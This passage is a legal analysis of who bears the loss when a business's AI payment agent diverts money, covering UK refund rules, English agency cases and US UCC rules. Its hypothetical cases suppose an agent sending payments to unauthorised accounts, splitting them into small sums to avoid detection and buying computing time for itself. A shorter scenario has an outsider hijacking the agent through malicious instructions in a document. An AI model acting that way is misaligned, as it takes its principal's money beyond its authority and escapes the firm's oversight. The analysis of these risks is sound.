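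UK Finance counts a loss in the year the bank closes the claim, so its 2025 figures can include payments made before the rules took effect. For example, someone might put money into a fake investment in May 2024, discover the fraud in November 2025 and have the claim closed that December. Such delays are common with investment scams, which victims may take an average of 18 months to report.

To compare periods fairly, Frontier Economics counts the value of only the scams that victims reported within six months. When it groups its data by claim date and leaves out investment scams, its figures broadly match UK Finance's.

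This explains most of the contradiction, but it doesn't show that investment fraud fell. Frontier Economics says nobody can reliably judge that yet. If the slow scams fell as much as the quick ones, the total reduction would be £91 million a year instead of £73 million.

### Tighter checks on incoming money

For the wholesaler, the most useful part of the rules may be the requirement that the receiving bank pay half of the victim's refund. Before October 2024, a bank whose customer received the proceeds of a scam generally did not have to refund the victim. Now it can lose money whenever it fails to notice a mule account.

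Banks responded by improving their checks on incoming payments, mostly with new software that profiles customers and transactions. One bank told Frontier Economics that without the rules it would not have made major changes to its mule controls during another large programme. A payment firm that had not signed the earlier voluntary refund code began a review led by its chief executive, then strengthened its monitoring of incoming money and added a way to hold risky payments. These are the firms' own accounts, but they fit the large falls at the firms that had received the most scam money.

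We infer from this evidence that the wholesaler benefits. Suppose a pensioner sends money to a fraudster on Monday and reports it on Tuesday. Her bank notifies the receiving bank within two hours, and the receiving bank blocks the account. On Wednesday, the wholesaler's agent sends £2,300 to the same account. The receiving bank can stop that payment, even though it would owe the wholesaler nothing under the refund rules.

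Nobody has measured how often this happens. The evaluation covers consumers, so it can't show whether diverted payments from larger firms fell. It cites £76 million of APP losses in 2025 from non-personal accounts, most of them business accounts, but gives no earlier figure. That is about 13% of UK Finance's total for the year, and some of it will have come from microenterprises that could claim.

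Larger firms may benefit less. A bank may adjust its software to detect the scams it must reimburse, and a pensioner's transfer to a money mule looks different from a wholesaler's payment to a supplier. Fraudsters who find consumers harder to rob may turn to businesses. The wholesaler's bank also has no new liability for the wholesaler's payments, though it may use the same improved software for all its customers.

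### Payment delays and European law

Stopping a payment before it leaves would avoid the question of refunds. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026) lists British legislation on delayed payments as a separate policy outside its evaluation.

How much a bank's power to delay payments helps with an AI agent depends on what the bank must suspect before using it. If the law requires suspicion of fraud by an outsider, the power would cover the case of the forged letter to the print shop's agent, but not a diversion by the agent alone.

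At the time, though, the bank usually can't tell which of these has happened. A receiving account with a bad record would give it the same grounds for suspicion in both cases. A new account with no bad record would give it much weaker grounds, so a firm that wants payments to such accounts delayed would do better to agree on this in its bank contract.

The British refund rules don't cover payments from the wholesaler's account in the euro area. Its position there depends on European law, including the Payment Services Regulation that the European Commission proposed in 2023. The provisions on monitoring, blocking and liability are the important ones for a firm with an AI agent that makes payments. A duty to refund deceived consumers would not help the wholesaler, but a duty to monitor and block suspicious payments could, even if no outsider had deceived anyone.

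### The five cases

The wholesaler gets no refund in any of the five cases, so the table gives refund chances only for the print shop. It then shows the effect of tighter checks at the receiving bank, which could help either firm.

| Case | Refund if the agent diverts | Refund if an outsider deceives the agent | Tighter checks on incoming money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed account | Unlikely | Arguable | May stop it if the account looks like a mule account |
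| Invented supplier | Unlikely | Arguable | The same |
| Genuine seller | No | Arguable if the outsider arranged the purchase | No effect |
| Small sums | Unlikely | Arguable for the whole series | More chances to notice a suspicious account |
| Other rail | No | No | No effect on a card payment |

The print shop's best claim is in the changed-account case, if an outsider supplied the false account number. The owner can then produce the forged letter, name the supplier she meant to pay and show that the money went to someone else. If the agent chose the account itself, she has no forged letter to use as evidence.

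If the supplier was invented, she would need evidence that a person set up the false business or sent its invoices. The name on the receiving account might lead the police to that person, but the bank may decide the claim before the police find anyone.

In the small-sums case, the rules are fairly generous about time, because the 13-month limit starts only from the last payment. But the owner also has to report the scam promptly once she suspects it. If the agent reads the shop's emails and reconciles its accounts, she may not suspect anything for years.

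## When a bank must question an authorised instruction, and who bears the loss

If the wholesaler's agent diverts £2,300, the British refund rules for APP fraud won't help the firm, so general law and the firm's contract with its bank determine who bears the loss. A bank may normally take money from a customer's account only for payments that bind the customer. The bank will argue that the agent's instruction bound the wholesaler because it came with valid credentials, while the wholesaler will argue that it never wanted the payment.

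### Actual and apparent authority

English law has long dealt with this dispute about human agents by distinguishing actual authority from apparent authority. Actual authority is what the principal (the person or firm the agent acts for) has agreed with the agent. Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led somebody else to believe. Suppose the wholesaler has told its bank that a bookkeeper may make payments, but has privately told her to pay nothing above £5,000. She has no actual authority to pay £6,000, but the bank can rely on her apparent authority because it doesn't know about the limit.

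A dishonest agent can have apparent authority, but not actual authority. Lord Leggatt explained in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), a unanimous UK Supreme Court decision, that no sane person would agree to let an agent defraud them. One of his examples is Lord Terrington, a solicitor who could sign cheques for his client Sir Harold Reckitt "without restriction" and used one to buy himself a Rolls-Royce. The House of Lords decided that Terrington was still not authorised to spend Sir Harold's money on himself, and Sir Harold won his claim against the company that took the cheque.

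That company couldn't rely on apparent authority either, because the circumstances should have made it ask whether Terrington was allowed to pay his own debts with his client's money. Anyone who has reason to believe that an agent lacks authority must make the inquiries a reasonable person would make.

### Consent under the Payment Services Regulations

The Payment Services Regulations 2017 add a separate test for electronic payments in Britain. A payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment, but the regulations do not require it to refund an authorised one.

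The payer and its bank agree on how the payer gives consent. Ashurst's *AI Powered Payment Agents* warns that a customer's agreement with a shop or another third party may therefore not be enough to show consent. For the wholesaler, the answer depends mainly on its contract with the bank. If the contract treats every instruction sent with the wholesaler's API key as consent, a diverted payment probably counts as authorised. If the contract accepts instructions only from named employees, and one of them has let the agent use her log-in, the wholesaler can argue that it never consented in the agreed form. The bank may reply that the wholesaler failed to keep its credentials safe.

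The regulations also treat a payment as correctly executed if the bank followed the account number in the instruction. In the changed-account case, the bank has done that, even though the instruction named Bexford Boxes.

### An agent that is not a legal person

An AI agent can't make an agreement with the wholesaler, so it can't have actual authority in the usual sense. It is also unclear whether a court would call software dishonest.

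A court could treat the agent as a tool, so that its instructions are the wholesaler's own, much like a standing order. Or it could apply the rules for human agents, under which the wholesaler's instructions would define the agent's actual authority and the credentials would give it apparent authority to make other payments. Either way, the wholesaler probably bears the loss if the bank had no reason for doubt. The choice matters when the bank did have reason for doubt, because a bank can hardly question a tool's authority. No court appears to have decided the point.

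Lawyers writing about AI agents disagree on how much of the law is settled. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* considers disputes between American customers and their banks mostly easy to resolve. A customer who gives credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is responsible for what the third party does with them, unless the customer had told the bank that the third party was no longer authorised or the bank broke its own security procedures. Goodwin expects harder disputes between customers and the platforms that provide agents. Its example is an agent that books a flight meeting all the customer's criteria but leaving only one hour to clear customs, recheck the bags and catch the next plane.

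Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) considers not only the agent's credentials but also whether it acted within the substance of its authority. For instance, an agent might pay a genuine invoice twice or pay for disputed goods. Ashfords argues that people will not trust agents if customers bear all such losses, but that useful automation could become uneconomic if providers bear them all. Freshfields suggests that regulators might copy the APP refund rules. Until then, it says, financial institutions could agree to share the risk with agent developers.

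These views conflict less than they seem to. Goodwin describes the existing American law that governs a customer and its bank, while Ashfords mainly advises companies that want to sell agents. The wholesaler might have a good claim against the company that sold it the agent but none against its bank.

### Barclays v Quincecare

The English rule closest to this problem requires a bank to hold a payment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a customer's agent is stealing the money. Lawyers call it the Quincecare duty, after a case decided in 1988.

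Barclays agreed to lend money to a company called Quincecare to buy four chemist's shops. The company's chairman, Harry Stiller, stole the money by telling the bank to send it to a firm of solicitors, who passed it on to an American account on his instructions. When Barclays sued for repayment of the loan, Quincecare argued that the bank should not have followed Stiller's instruction.

The judge, Steyn, decided that a bank must not pay while it has reasonable grounds, even without proof, to believe that the order is an attempt to misappropriate the customer's money. This was a compromise between holding banks liable only if they had acted without integrity, which he thought too lenient, and holding them liable whenever someone could speculate about fraud, which he thought impractical. Relevant factors include the customer's standing, the amount, the urgency, any unusual features and how easily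 the bank can make enquiries. Barclays won because it had no good reason to doubt Stiller.

Soon afterwards, the Court of Appeal heard a case about a solicitor who had gambled with money from his firm's client account. It asked whether a reasonable banker would have seen a serious or real possibility of fraud, even if fraud was not probable. The firm's bank won this case too.

### Singularis v Daiwa

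A bank lost in *Singularis v Daiwa*. Singularis managed the personal assets of its only shareholder, Maan Al Sanea, who alone could sign for its bank accounts. In June 2009 the investment bank Daiwa was holding about $204 million for the company. Over the next few weeks Daiwa followed instructions to pay the money to other companies in Al Sanea's group. Singularis could then no longer pay its creditors, and its liquidators sued Daiwa.

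CMS's *Supreme Court unanimously dismisses appeal in Singularis v Daiwa* lists what the High Court thought should have alerted the bank:

- Daiwa was aware that Al Sanea and his businesses had money troubles.
- Other people to whom Singularis owed money might have had a claim to the cash, as Daiwa also knew.
- There were signs that something was wrong with the way he ran the account.
- An agreement about hospital expenses, used to justify the largest payments, had never come up before.
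- Daiwa had checked some earlier payment requests much more strictly.

A week before the payments began, Daiwa's compliance staff told colleagues to be careful with the account. The High Court held the bank liable but reduced the damages by 25%, to at most $153 million, for the faults of Al Sanea and the company's inactive directors.

Daiwa argued that Al Sanea effectively was the company, so the company had defrauded itself. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Singularis Holdings Ltd v Daiwa Capital Markets Europe Ltd* (2019), this failed because the duty exists to protect companies from people they trust with their money, and it would be worthless if the thief's fraud counted as the company's own. By the same reasoning, the wholesaler's bank should not avoid liability by arguing that the agent's purpose was the firm's purpose. However, the summary assumes that a company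 acts "through the medium of real human beings".

Cases like this are rare. CMS wrote in 2019 that no other financial institution had been found in breach of the Quincecare duty, although a judge had found a bank in breach of much the same duty in 1972. The warning signs at Daiwa were much stronger than any the wholesaler's bank would see in a £2,300 payment for boxes.

### Philipp v Barclays

In 2018 a fraudster posing as an official investigator convinced Fiona Philipp and her husband that their savings had to go to "safe accounts". Mrs Philipp visited a Barclays branch twice and sent a total of £700,000 to two companies in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays phoned her before each payment, and she confirmed both. She later claimed that the Quincecare duty required Barclays not to make the payments.

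The Supreme Court disagreed. She had given the instructions herself, so there was no agent whose authority the bank could doubt. Lord Leggatt said that a bank must promptly carry out a customer's clear instruction, and that the wisdom of the payment isn't the bank's concern. But the court let her pursue a narrower claim that Barclays had been too slow to try to recall the money. She reported the fraud on 27 March, and the bank first tried to recall the money on or after 31 May.

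Lord Leggatt also gave the Quincecare duty a new basis. Steyn had assumed that the chairman's order was valid and then weighed the bank's duty to obey it against its duty of care. In Lord Leggatt's view, the two duties never conflict. A dishonest agent has no actual authority, and has no apparent authority either if the bank has reasonable grounds for suspicion but pays without making inquiries. In that case, the bank can't charge the payment to the customer's account.

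That would help the wholesaler, because a firm that only wants the payment back does not have to prove that a phone call would have exposed the diversion. This would be hard to prove if the finance director would have relied on the agent's own records when answering the call.

Mrs Philipp had pointed to the size of the payments and the unfamiliar foreign companies. These facts didn't count as warning signs, because she knew them as well as the bank did. But the wholesaler's finance director may never have seen the agent's payment. An unusual amount or payee could therefore count as a warning sign if a court treats the firm and its agent as separate. If the court treats the agent as a tool, the bank can argue that the firm knew what its own software had entered.

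An Australian test that Lord Leggatt mentioned but did not adopt might suit software better. Under this test, a bank should not pay if a reasonable banker would know that the customer, knowing what the bank knows, would object. A court could apply the test without deciding whether software can be dishonest.

### What puts a bank on notice

A bank doesn't have to look for diversions until it has some reason to suspect one. In *Tacking fraud*, Bergson (2026) says that a bank has no general duty to investigate, but must ask questions once particular facts call for them. Bergson was one of Barclays' barristers in *Philipp*, but a 2025 Court of Appeal decision, *Giwa v JNFX*, supports his view. The court confirmed that someone dealing with an agent has to make inquiries only if there is reason to believe the agent lacks authority.

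The wholesaler therefore can't win simply by showing that better software would have caught the payment. It has to show what the bank knew. The alarm rates from earlier sections give a rough idea of how strong different warnings are:

| Warning | Share that are real, in the earlier examples and trial |
|---|---|
| No match on any payment | 1 in 10,500 |
| No match on the first payment after a change of account number | 1 in 54 |
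| Alarm in Pay.UK's trial of fraud detection | 1 in 6 |

English courts have not set a percentage for a "serious or real possibility". It must mean more than 1 in 10,500, since a bank that held every payment with that risk would constantly be holding honest ones. A risk of 1 in 6 might well be enough. The result at 1 in 54 is hard to predict, though a court might consider that one phone call could settle the matter.

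It is also unclear whether a bank "knows" what only its software has recorded. In a case about a bank that had received stolen money, Lord Sumption counted as part of a bank's knowledge what it would know if it reasonably understood the information it already had. On that approach, a high fraud score that nobody read could count against the bank.

Once it has grounds for suspicion, the bank has to check that the customer really authorised the payment. Messaging the agent would be a poor way to check, but the bank may do so without realising that software reads the firm's messages. The wholesaler should tell the bank in writing who can confirm a payment and what the agent may not do. If the bank knows that the agent may pay only for stock and packaging, a payment to a cloud company at least gives it a reason to ask.

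### The English test in the five cases

These results assume that a court applies the rules for human agents to software.

| Case | What the bank might know | Must it hold the payment and ask? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed account | Name mismatch, new account number, any bad record | Possibly, if several signs coincide |
| Invented supplier | Any bad record of the account | Only if the record is bad |
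| Genuine seller | A payment to a well-known company | No |
| Small sums | A series of ordinary payments | Not until it learns something about the account |
| Other rail | Nothing about the purchase | No |

The agent's purchase of computing time resembles Terrington's payment for his Rolls-Royce, because in both cases an honest seller took the principal's money. But Terrington was visibly paying for his own car, whereas the agent buys the computing time in the wholesaler's name.

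In the small-sums case, the loss could shift from the firm to the bank partway through. Suppose the agent has sent nine payments of £2,270 to an account when the wholesaler's bank receives a credible report that the account belongs to a fraudster. The firm probably bears the loss on those nine, which is £20,430. If the bank then makes three more payments without querying them, it may have to return £6,810.

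For a card payment, the card issuer's position depends on the card contract and what the issuer knows. The wholesaler's bank doesn't see the purchase, so it can't be on notice of it.

### American payment orders

American law puts more weight on the security procedure that the bank and its customer agreed in advance. The rules for business transfers are in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted in nearly identical form. Sections 4A-202 and 4A-203 allocate the loss as follows:

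1. The firm bears the loss if it authorised the order or if agency law binds it to the order.
2. If neither is true, the order still counts as the firm's if the bank and the firm had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure. The bank must prove that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and any written restrictions the firm had imposed.
3. The firm can still pass the loss to the bank by proving where the order did not come from. It must show that nobody entrusted with its payment duties caused the order, directly or indirectly. It must also rule out anyone who got into its payment systems or obtained the security information from a source it controlled.

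The third rule protects a firm from, for example, a thief who obtained the codes from the bank, but not from the firm's own bookkeeper.

A security procedure that checks the agent's key will approve every payment the agent sends, including the diverted ones. The wholesaler's best protection is therefore a written restriction, which could tell the bank to accept no order above $5,000, or none to an account outside the wholesaler's permitted-payee list. If the bank agrees and then accepts a prohibited order, it can't rely on the security procedure to hold the wholesaler to it. The bank would also struggle to claim that the agent had apparent authority, since it knew about the restriction. The bank need not follow an instruction that conflicts with its customer contract, so the wholesaler should put the restriction in that contract.

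### Whether "person" includes an AI agent

The third rule refers to a "person" whom the firm entrusted with payment duties. The Code's definition covers individuals, companies, governments and other legal or commercial entities, and software doesn't obviously fit any of these. The wholesaler might argue that no entrusted person caused the diverted payment, so the bank should bear the loss.

The argument is probably wrong. An entrusted person can also cause an order indirectly, as an employee with payment duties presumably did by giving the agent its key. A court that sees the agent as equipment may also treat its orders as the firm's own, which would bind the firm without the court having to decide who counts as a person.

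If an outsider took control of the agent through malicious instructions in a document, someone is to blame, but the firm is hardly better off. The bank can argue that the outsider gained access to the firm's payment systems through the agent.

### Account numbers and cheques

In the changed-account case, an American receiving bank sees the name Bexford Boxes and somebody else's account number. Section 4A-207 allows the bank to pay by number unless it knows that the name and number identify different people, and it has no duty to compare them. The firm must still cover the payment if its own bank had notified it that banks may pay by number alone. Since a bank can put this notice in its standard contract, the firm will usually bear the loss.

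Cheques fall under Article 3 of the Code. Suppose the agent writes a cheque to Bexford Boxes, and an accomplice endorses it in Bexford's name and pays it into his own account. Banks normally bear the loss from a forged endorsement. Section 3-405 shifts it to the employer if the forger was an employee trusted with responsibility for its cheques, such as supplying payees' names, or someone working with that employee. Section 3-404 has a similar effect if the payee is fictitious, or if the person whose intention determines the payee did not intend the named payee to have the money. Under both sections, a bank that failed to take ordinary care may have to share the loss.

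Here the firm has a better argument that its agent falls outside the rules. Section 3-405 counts independent contractors as employees but does not mention software. When a machine signs a cheque, the intention that matters under the Code is that of the person who supplied the payee's name, and if an AI agent supplied it, there may be no such person. A court could still extend the rules to AI agents, or decide that the firm's carelessness contributed to the forgery.

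None of this helps with cheque 1044 to the invented supplier. The name on the cheque is the account holder's true name, so nobody had to forge an endorsement.

### Should banks bear more of the loss?

Banks that rarely pay for diversions have little financial reason to look for them. The British Consumers' Association made a similar argument about APP fraud in 2016, when it told the regulator that liability would encourage banks to try to prevent it. Mule controls improved after the refund rules began, which suggests the association was at least partly right. In *Singularis*, the UK Supreme Court also recognised a public interest in requiring banks to help uncover financial crime.

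Rules that depend on what a bank knows can discourage it from learning more. An American receiving bank that compares names may discover a mismatch and lose its right to rely on the account number. An English bank that examines payments more closely may find more facts that oblige it to ask questions. Banks have other reasons to monitor payments, including their liability for thefts by outsiders, so the effect may be small.

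The main objection to a wider duty is that it would delay honest payments. If the wholesaler's bank held 1% of them for questioning, about nine payments to suppliers would be late every month. A bank that refuses a payment also takes a legal risk. In a New Zealand case that Lord Leggatt discusses, a bank refused to pay because it reasonably believed that paying would assist a breach of trust. It could not show any actual wrongdoing, so it had no defence when its customer sued.

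Paying a suspicious instruction can be safer for a bank than refusing it, even when the bank should have made inquiries first. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright points out that if the instruction turns out to be honest, a bank that paid without inquiry has still acted within the customer's instructions. Banks can use contract terms to reduce the risk of refusing. The terms in *Philipp* gave Barclays a right to decline payments it reasonably connected with fraud, but no duty to do so.

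The legal scholar Peter Watts would narrow the existing English duty. He proposes that a bank should follow an authorised agent's instructions unless the bank actually knows that the agent is dishonest or deliberately ignores the dishonesty. This is close to the standard that protected Park Bank against Koss. Lord Leggatt rejected Watts's proposal because a bank that relies unreasonably on an agent's authority shouldn't expect immunity. He thought that a test of reasonableness could allow for the speed and volume of modern banking.

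There is also a limit to what a bank can sensibly judge. English courts have said since at least 1852 that it is not for a banker to ask why a customer wants to withdraw money. A duty to stop the payment in the genuine-seller case would require the bank to decide whether a wholesaler needs computing time, which the wholesaler's managers can judge much more easily. The argument for more bank liability is stronger where the bank has better information than the customer, such as a bad report about the receiving account.

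### The Treasury's question

The UK government now allows banks to delay certain payments by up to 72 hours if they need more time to contact the customer. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect authorised push payment (APP) fraud, which may not cover a payment that an AI agent diverted on its own.

HM Treasury's consultation of July 2026 goes further and asks how the regulations should adapt to payments by AI agents. Question 15 asks whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The government has already committed to start revoking the current authentication regulations so that the Financial Conduct Authority can write outcomes-based rules. It has made no similar commitment on consent or liability. Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026) gives the consultation's closing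 date as 6 October 2026. The government does not appear to have published a response.

If new rules treated a payment outside the agent's agreed limits as unauthorised, the bank might have to refund the wholesaler. The wholesaler would still bear the loss if a payment were diverted within those limits, unless the rules also considered the payment's purpose. The bank would then need some way to know that purpose.
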